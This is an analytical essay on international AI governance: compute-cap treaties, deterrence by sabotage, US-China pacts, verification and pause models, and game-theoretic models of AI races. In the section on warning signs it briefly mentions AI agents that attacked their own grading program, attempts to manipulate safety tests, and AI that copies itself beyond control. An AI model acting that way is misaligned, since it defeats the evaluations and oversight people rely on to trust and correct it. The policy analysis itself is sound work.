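Other proposals set numerical limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that would ban developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The most detailed successor is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. It proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

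Their draft would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing models.

Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, they would take two years to reach the upper limit, so small sites matter little at today's efficiency.

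The computing power needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, so the draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a run at the limit could therefore achieve what takes 243 times as much computing today (3⁵ = 243). Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own. Since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

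The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council. They would use offers of security and access to AI, or sanctions, to get other countries to join. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could go as far as to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

The most serious objection is to the research ban. Officials would have to decide which ideas in computer science are too dangerous to pursue and keep track of the people who might pursue them, and some governments would abuse that power. Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would end up in control of a superintelligence, which would be a much greater threat to freedom. This is a good reply if superintelligence is coming fairly soon, but to someone who doubts that, the ban would mean accepting certain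 surveillance to prevent a speculative danger.

Scher and colleagues also admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. They suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with measures that increase transparency. But they want the halt to come before anyone trains a model that can do much of AI research by itself, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Amodei says AI systems were already doing more of this research by the summer of 2026, so a gradual approach may take too long for the treaty as drafted to work.

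### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (the director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. Wang had called on America to win the AI war two months earlier, but the three warned that trying to win it outright would provoke an attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then strike data centres if nothing else worked. Since every major power could expect this, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the great powers' situation. To make it more stable, they want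 governments to be clear about how they would respond to a threatening project, and to build data centres away from cities.

Katzke and Futerman saw the same threat of attack as one of the dangers of racing. Whether the threat prevents war or causes it depends largely on whether both sides know what would trigger an attack. Unlike a nuclear attack, a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary business until quite late, because the data centres that train a dangerous model also serve paying customers. A government that waited for certainty might act too late, but one that acted too early would be attacking a nuclear power over an ordinary commercial product. Rendall and colleagues doubt that any government would take that risk, and a rival that shares their doubt will not be deterred.

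Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also allows something like sabotage as a last resort, but only after a country has crossed a limit that everyone knows and has ignored diplomacy and sanctions. That makes the threat clearer and probably more credible. Deterrence therefore works better with inspection than alone.

### Several bodies instead of one

Carnegie proposes a "regime complex" instead of a single authority. This is a group of overlapping institutions, none in charge of the others, that could be set up without waiting for a treaty. They would assess the science, set standards, share the benefits of AI with poorer countries, and protect collective security. Nearly every country might join the scientific body, while a few like-minded governments handled a sensitive security problem and companies had seats where their knowledge was needed.

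The Carnegie Endowment's suggestions for security come mostly from arms control, though it does not really reject the climate model. It lists climate policy as an existing regime complex, with its treaties, scientific panel, funds and networks of cities. On security, it suggests that rival powers could agree on codes of conduct for AI in areas such as nuclear weapons, tell each other about military systems they deploy, and coordinate export controls. For the most extreme risks, it points to asteroid tracking, which governments already fund even though a disaster is very unlikely in any given year.

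Carnegie acknowledges that, with nobody in charge, several institutions may work on some problems and none on others. It also acknowledges that governments can choose whichever body suits them or set up a rival one, and that the United States and China are especially likely to do so.

The order in which the bodies would appear is also a problem. Carnegie expects a scientific body first and broad agreement on security last, and the UN's scientific panel of 2025 fits that forecast. Such a system could meet and publish reports for years without affecting the race, though in the meantime it can still develop the standards and measurements that inspectors will need.

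### Narrow pacts between Washington and Beijing

Three days after Amodei's essay, Wagman (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments could make a pact without trust or shared values. She thinks they only need to agree on a few catastrophes that both want to avoid, such as losing control of an AI system that can copy itself. Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that fights money laundering.

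She would have them agree in advance on warning signs that would slow or stop certain kinds of development, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs might include a rapid rise in how much AI research the models do by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual increase in the use of chips. Such a pact would restrict them little as long as nothing alarming happened, which should make it easier to sign.

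It would be much harder to apply. Most of the signs are visible only inside companies, so each government would need access to the other's developers or would have to believe their figures. A company close to a breakthrough would also gain the most from disputing that a sign had appeared. Some signs may already have appeared, if Amodei is right about AI research and about the agents that attacked their own grading program. In that case, negotiators would have to set the thresholds above today's levels or begin with a slowdown. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying makes sense.

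Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, are more cautious. They think the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss. Two months earlier, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) had explained what such discussions could achieve, calling the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks for its own sake, whatever the other did, and they would share what they learned, such as ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen. A technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

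Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe Chinese promises, but in a long technical conversation they can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other has abandoned safety altogether. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus and concedes that safety in parallel may not be enough, since two countries can both get better at testing their models and still race.

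Others object that deals between the US and China cover too little. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* argues that "surgical collaboration won't be enough" and that security will require close economic, cultural and scientific ties, which would also let each country see more of what the other is doing. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, points out that a few states hold all the nuclear weapons, in known places and under clear chains of command. AI models spread much more widely. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang therefore prefers an early-warning system to the Cold War hotline, the usual model for an AI incident channel.

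There is also disagreement about how to bargain with China. Sheehan warns against letting China offer more safety in return for more American chips, because a government that makes a half-hearted concession will not do the difficult work. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten China's trade to get one. The two may have different agreements in mind. An exchange of testing methods is worthless if one side isn't interested, but a cap on training can work even if a country joined under pressure, provided inspectors can tell whether it complies.

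The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, took a position between these two ahead of the AI talks the governments had planned for September 2026. It expected no treaty but wanted both sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

### What inspectors could see

All of these designs except safety in parallel depend on noticing when a country breaks its word. Even sabotage requires a rival to know that a target exists. In an AI agreement, limits on physical things would be the easiest to verify, and limits on knowledge the hardest.

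| What the agreement covers | What inspectors could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | How many leave the factories and who receives them | Where the chips sold before tracking began are now |
| Large data centres | Their location, number of chips and power use | Whether the work inside is permitted |
| Declared training runs | The computing power used, and whether the methods are on an approved list | Whether there are other runs that nobody declared |
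| Chips already installed | Whether they are training a model or serving customers, if inspectors have physical access | Nearly everything, without such access |
| Small sites | Very little | Whether better methods have made them dangerous |
| Research | What researchers and whistleblowers say about it | What people have discovered |

The chip supply is the most promising place to start. According to Carnegie, companies in the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan design and produce over 90 per cent of specialised AI chips. The data centres that hold the most chips are also hard to hide, since the largest new ones draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

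Inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location how it is being used, because the same chip can run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. Engineers are working on tamper-resistant devices that would report this use, but these are at an early stage. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access at first and reduce it as the devices improved. They also insist on finding chips that companies already own, since each government would assume that the other had declared only some of them.

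Better algorithms make all of this harder over time. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks equally fast. A limit of 16 chips would have to drop to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Ordinary computers would eventually matter too, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring those doubtful and morally undesirable. Inspectors can verify a hardware limit reasonably well today, but the limit will gradually protect less unless research also slows.

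Dodge and Hochberg are therefore right that nobody can verify everything an AI treaty might cover. But inspectors only need to catch enough violations, early enough, that cheating isn't worth the risk.

### Why a pause gets harder to check

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to calculate how much checking would be enough. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same while they comply, but both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more computing power to cheat with.

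At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level, and the leader would have that long to discover the cheating and respond. The catch-up time is twice the six-month gap because the follower normally makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn once the leader has stopped. Gan takes the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and works backwards to infer that learning from the leader must account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and to 5.7 months after two years.

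Gan then asks when both countries would prefer to comply. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each, a race 1 and successful cheating 3.2. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in a race. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth 1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) on average. This falls to 2.5 when p is about 32 per cent, so inspectors need to catch only about one cheat in three to make cheating unattractive.

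That is surprisingly little, and it gets harder to achieve as the available time shrinks. The countries need twice as much monitoring to have the same chance of catching a cheat in half the time. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to them than racing, which limits how much monitoring they will pay for. At the costs Gan assumes, monitoring becomes too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

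The date depends heavily on the assumptions, as Gan's other calculations show.

| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| It takes two months to respond to cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
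| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and does not learn from it | Never worth it |

In the last row, the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind. It can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which makes an agreement between such close rivals impossible. Halving the cost of monitoring would make one possible again. Cheaper inspection technology is therefore worth developing even if no treaty is likely soon, and it matters more if China narrows the gap with the United States.

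These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan chose the values of cooperating, racing and cheating without evidence to estimate them from. The costs of monitoring leave out the damage inspectors could do by learning military or commercial secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider a major reason why arms control is rare. Gan also assumes that a follower wins something important as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. If only finishing first mattered, a secret advance would fail in the main example, because the leader would still finish first once the pause ended.

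A deterrence rate of one in three also provides less safety than it seems to. It makes cheating a bad bet on average, but a government that cheats would succeed about two times out of three. Leaders who are overconfident, or who value an advantage more than Gan assumes, might take the chance. A treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, and not just to make cheating a bad bet, would need much more monitoring.

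Gan's calculations also show that a threat to restart the race can fail if the race seems too dangerous. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is about 80 per cent if both countries race from the start, but 2.3 per cent if they complete a three-year pause. If the leader believed these numbers, it would rather keep waiting than restart the race after catching the follower breaking the pause. The follower would know this, so the threat would not deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation is then worthwhile from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

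In Gan's equations, the catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows during the pause, so it would stay at 12 months if companies stopped adding chips. That would be a much larger sacrifice for companies, which also need new chips to serve their customers. Scher and colleagues discuss a stronger option, dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to respond. Scher and colleagues decided against this option because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

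The limited time an agreement can last is a serious problem for long pauses. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. Governments could extend an agreement by paying for better monitoring or tightening the detection rules each year. They could also plan a shorter pause from the start, but they would then have to decide how to end it.

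### How an agreement should end

Most proposals say much more about the limits than about when to lift them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this a serious gap, since a government may refuse to sign if it can't see a way out. Finke examined eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies the conditions that would show it had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

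Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power used for training AI, and looks for the best condition for raising the cap. The condition should reflect the real danger, leave governments some freedom, be easy to verify and have worked before. No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to resume at full speed. A long period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to verify, but it mostly shows that existing models are safe and gives little evidence about the stronger ones that would follow.

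A condition that measured safety directly would be better, but nobody knows how to write one. Finke gives the example of a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, governments would have raised the cap too soon.

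Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision while keeping the limits in force. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This resembles the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the ozone layer before deciding what to do about it. But the AI limits would apply from the first day, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

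Because extending the limits requires agreement, the plan seems to favour whoever wants them to end. A government could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and be free of the limits after five years. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could approve the conditions, so that no single country could block them. But if that group left out the United States or China, the excluded country would have a good reason not to sign.

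A country could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete with its members. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so members would have time to respond before the newcomer could finish one. Notice periods in earlier treaties range from three months for the Biological Weapons Convention to two years for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, so four months is fairly short. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if every country able to build frontier AI had signed.

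Finke's five years are hard to reconcile with Gan's 18.9 months, although Gan's countries stop making their AI more capable, while Finke's only cap computing power, so their models would keep improving through better data and algorithms. Cheating would gain a country less if it was already allowed to make progress, but the models would also become more dangerous while the new organisation was still deciding what counted as safe. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model trained at the cap in the fifth year could match one that would have needed 81 times as much computing power in the first year. Governments that want a five-year agreement would therefore have to review the cap well before the agreement ends and be willing to lower it.

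## Which game the rivals are playing

The four positions disagree first about what a rival would do if it knew the other side was holding back. Those who want to stay ahead expect the rival to race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Critics of the race mostly expect it to hold back too, as in the stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects it, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest. Supporters of treaties can accept either game, but each requires a different treaty. In a stag hunt, reassuring each side about the other may be enough, while in a prisoner's dilemma the treaty must also penalize cheating.

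### How much trust a stag hunt needs

In the payoff tables of the first section, a state can end up with one of four results. Game theorists call them R (both hold back), T (racing alone), P (both race) and S (holding back while the other races). Let q be the chance, as state A sees it, that state B will hold back. On average, A then gets

- qR + (1 − q)S by holding back, and
- qT + (1 − q)P by racing.

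A should hold back if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means that q(R − T) must be at least (1 − q)(P − S). When R is larger than T, this gives

q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. A loses R − T if it races against a rival that holds back, and P − S if it holds back against a rival that races. The larger the second loss is relative to the first, the more trust A needs.

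With the first section's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2, so A holds back if it thinks B is at least as likely as not to do the same. If A comes to believe that being left behind would mean domination, and S drops from 0 to −3, the threshold rises to 4/5, although B has done nothing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about cooperation partly because they give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, which lowers the threshold to 1/9.

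Verification raises q. If inspectors report for two years that B's data centres do only permitted work, q might rise from 0.6 to 0.9, enough to pass even the higher threshold. A promise to share the benefits of AI with whoever comes second would also help, by making S less bad. If S rose from −3 to −1, A would need a q of only 0.67.

The larger the prize for racing alone (T), the more confident A must be that B will hold back before A will do the same. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold probability is 0.67 when T is 2.5 and 0.91 when T is 2.9. Once T is above 3, A would race even if it were certain that B was holding back, and the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

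Inspectors can still help in a prisoner's dilemma, because they reduce the expected gain from cheating. Gan's model of a pause, described in the previous section, sets R at 2.5, T at 3.2, P at 1 and S at 0.6. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat in time, after which both sides race. Cheating is then worth 2.1 on average, less than the 2.5 from complying. Being cheated is worth 0.8 instead of 0.6, because half the time the victim finds out early enough to respond. The result is a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/3. But as Gan points out, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing course alone, so two governments that each expected the other to cheat could sign the treaty and both break it.

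### The prize and the danger

T, the value of racing alone, depends on how good it would be to win and how likely the winner is to lose control of what it builds. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, combines these in a simple model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it alone has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, in which case everyone loses D, and otherwise wins W. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Racing alone is therefore worth (1 − p)W − pD. When p is greater than W/(W + D), this is worse than mutual restraint, and the race becomes a stag hunt. That threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

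This formula does not include how bad it is to lose to a rival, so the post concludes that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct in the model, but the fear still raises the trust threshold. The table shows both effects when a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance of catastrophe | Game | Trust needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Trust needed if losing is five times as bad |
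|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 10% | On the border | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | Stag hunt | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | Stag hunt | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | Stag hunt | 26% | 51% |

A government that puts the danger at 15 per cent and greatly fears Chinese domination would therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, but it would still race unless it was 84 per cent sure that China would hold back too. American officials who favour racing seem to hold quite similar views, though many of them would put the danger lower.

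*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) defends the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. It argues that the prize for defecting lasts, unlike the catch of a fleet that overfishes its own sea, and that the first to build AGI may end the game before anyone can retaliate. Rivals also can't easily see each other's failures. The prize doesn't have to be real, because governments act on what they believe. But the post concedes that a racer likely to lose control of its AI gains very little by racing alone, which would make the game a stag hunt. The two posts therefore agree on most of the theory but disagree about what the people in charge believe, or could come to believe.

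Those people may not value the outcomes as their country would. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Losing also might not be so bad, because a rival's AI would still cure diseases and leave the loser alone. If the danger is also low, both sides may prefer racing together to holding back together. Game theorists call this Deadlock. No treaty can help the two sides, since they already have what they want, but other people might still suffer from the race.

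Uncertainty about the technology can favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) considers a case in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A front-runner that knew how much capability superintelligence required could be confident of winning, and might race. If nobody knows this, even the leader may lose, so a moratorium (an agreed halt) can be in its interest.

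In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries in which neither can choose to stop. One of them is certain to build AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster, less careful one. If being first is worth more than the extra risk, both are likely to hurry. If the extra risk outweighs the benefit of being first, they may still hurry, but an agreement between them is more stable.

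### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how careful the racers will be. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

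Suppose one team has a capability of 1.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, for a score of 0.5. A second team has a capability of 1.0 and chooses a safety level of 0.3, for a score of 0.7. The second team wins, and the world faces a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

The teams care about safety to some extent, because they value a disaster at 0 and their own success at 1. They value a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

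Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium. The easiest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one of them cuts s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by about ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between its own safe success and a rival's, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe if it did, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

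s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. More teams and more enmity both lower s, while a greater reward for skill raises it. When µ is close to 0, so that skill hardly counts, every team drops nearly all its precautions.

The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ is 2, for three levels of information.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
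|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the table, five teams are more dangerous than two at both levels of enmity, whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams merge, or at least build enough trust to care less about who wins. But when µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, five bitter rivals cause a disaster 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent for two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the better of two.

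### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Surprisingly, the risk rises from left to right in the table. A team that doesn't know how good it is can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so it behaves like an average team. Once it learns it is weak, it knows that taking risks is its only chance of winning.

When everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0 and the second team 0.9, with e at 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by going just below 0.4, so the leader has to go lower. It can stop at 0.1, because the second team could then catch it only by giving up all safety, which would make winning worthless. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Between bitter rivals, a lead of 0.1 therefore means a 90 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of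 1 or more means no chance of one.

This is worrying for frontier AI, since the leading developers are within months of each other on public tests and anyone can look up the ranking. Hiding results would not necessarily make the race safer, however. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and that open information can be safer than private information when there is little enmity and little reward for skill. The teams in their model also choose a safety level only once and can't make an agreement, so they can use information only to race.

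### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In that model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states again trade safety for performance, but better performance only makes victory more likely. The size of this advantage depends on m, which they call decisiveness. A state with a lead of k in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For a lead of 0.1, that is 52 per cent when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 99 per cent when m is 50.

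More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. A state that learns about its rival can find that the two are far apart, which calms the race, or that they are close, which makes it more dangerous. The calming effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, open information is safer than private information when decisiveness, m, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private information, as it is in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

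In a version of the model where the loser's tests are also dangerous, each state controls less of the total danger, so its caution does less good and both states become more reckless. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's and enmity is close to its maximum, states that know nothing about their capabilities choose about half as much safety as they do when only the winner's safety matters. This version is relevant to AI because several developers test dangerous systems before anyone has won.

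Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with history. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides still published their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much surer that a bomb was possible, and the United States increased its spending enormously. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made a close race public. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme a low priority, sped it up, and the United States launched a satellite within four months. South Africa, in contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

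The missile gap fits less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that open information would have calmed the Americans, who wrongly believed they were behind. But the United States learned in 1961 that it was far ahead, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves report that it had built over 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. Either the information came too late or something other than fear of the Soviet lead was driving production.

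Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and most new models fit that description. If superintelligence still requires a new idea, the race to build it might be less predictable, because a smaller laboratory could have the idea first.

### Rivals who can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a response to Amodei's call for pacing, models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can. If the best model gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. The result depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety knowledge.

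If the danger is low, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they race. This is closer to Deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither firm wants a mutual slowdown. The public might strongly want one, though, because the firms count only their own lost profits. If the danger is moderate, racing and pacing can both last, as in a stag hunt. If the danger is high, all-out racing can't last, because a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

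In one version of the model, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety knowledge grows half as fast as AI at full speed. Racing is the only stable pattern if the disaster rate, on the model's scale, is below 0.5, and pacing is the only one if the rate is above 1. If safety research speeds up to three-quarters of AI's full speed, these limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5. At a disaster rate of 0.6, either pattern could be stable before the change, but only pacing could be after it. Faster safety research therefore makes a race less deadly and also makes firms more willing to slow down, since they have less growth to give up.

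In this model, a firm can't race alone for long because its rival notices at once and speeds up too, which removes most of the temptation to cheat. The temptation returns when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building an AI model and releasing it, during which the rival sees nothing. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain a slower pace only if the delay is short enough. Frontier companies keep stronger models for internal use, so embedded evaluators who could report on those models would make a slowdown easier to sustain.

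Information therefore helps rivals who can respond to it, but does harm when all they can do is race harder. An inspector who quickly reports a forbidden training run is more useful than a public ranking that shows who is slightly ahead. Inspectors would probably also learn who is ahead, which is a reason to limit what they pass on.

### Paying a follower with discoveries

Instead of both sides slowing down, the leader could persuade the follower to drop out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies a bargain of this kind. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the follower stops trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the balance between states. Their model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with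 civilian nuclear power.

In the model, two states do research year after year, and nobody knows how much knowledge transformative AI will take. Each state's research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Under the bargain, the follower does no research, and the leader hands over an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the follower makes progress but stays equally far behind. If either side breaks the bargain, both race from then on. While it holds, the leader is sure to be first, the follower saves the cost of research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

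Paying the follower to stop racing wouldn't work as well as sharing discoveries with it. If the leader paid in installments, it would have no reason to continue once it was far enough ahead, and a follower that foresaw this would refuse the deal. A follower paid all at once could take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a reason to keep its word.

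The bargain can work best when the follower has little hope of winning, if ordinary AI advances are worth too little for a distant follower to bother with research. But if those advances are valuable and transformative AI matters a great deal, the gap between the rivals must be neither too large nor too small. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the follower is two discoveries behind, both sides accept the bargain. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because the follower is no longer a serious threat.

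China is close enough behind the United States for the American government to take it seriously, but that may also make China unwilling to accept a deal to share American technology. China would be agreeing to stay second permanently, which Salib thinks it will never do. The United States would have to offer the technology that its export controls are meant to withhold. Chinese developers already learn a lot from American models, so the offer would have to include something they can't copy. Sharing looks more promising for countries further behind, which might accept access to good models instead of building their own.

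### What the models leave out

Whether rivals meet once or many times can matter as much as the payoffs. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, cheating a cooperative rival yields 4, mutual cooperation 3 and mutual racing 1. If each round has a chance d of being followed by another, and one betrayal ends cooperation for good, cooperation is worthwhile when d is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one in three. If cheating wins the contest outright and yields 20, d must be at least 17/19, or about 89 per cent. Rivals therefore have room for restraint in a long competition but very little in a race to a finish line, because the winner doesn't expect another round. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the contest between the United States and China as a series of interactions for this reason, while Armstrong and colleagues have their teams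 choose once.

Most of the models have only two players, and restraint requires more trust when there are more. If mutual restraint fails as soon as anyone races, a company with four rivals has to trust all of them. If it needs at least a 50 per cent chance that all four will hold back, and they decide independently, it must be about 84 per cent sure of each one (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). A pact between the United States and China would be easier than one among all frontier developers, provided each government could control its own companies.

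Abraham and colleagues assume that governments can. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. If so, the American government could change much of the game by itself with a rule that applied to all these companies. The rule would remove their fear of each other but not their fear of China.

Domestic politics affects what leaders want. A president has more to gain from racing than the country does if voters would blame the president for falling behind and any disaster would come after the president left office. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites American reporters who found that President Biden's aides judged every move by whether it kept China from getting ahead.

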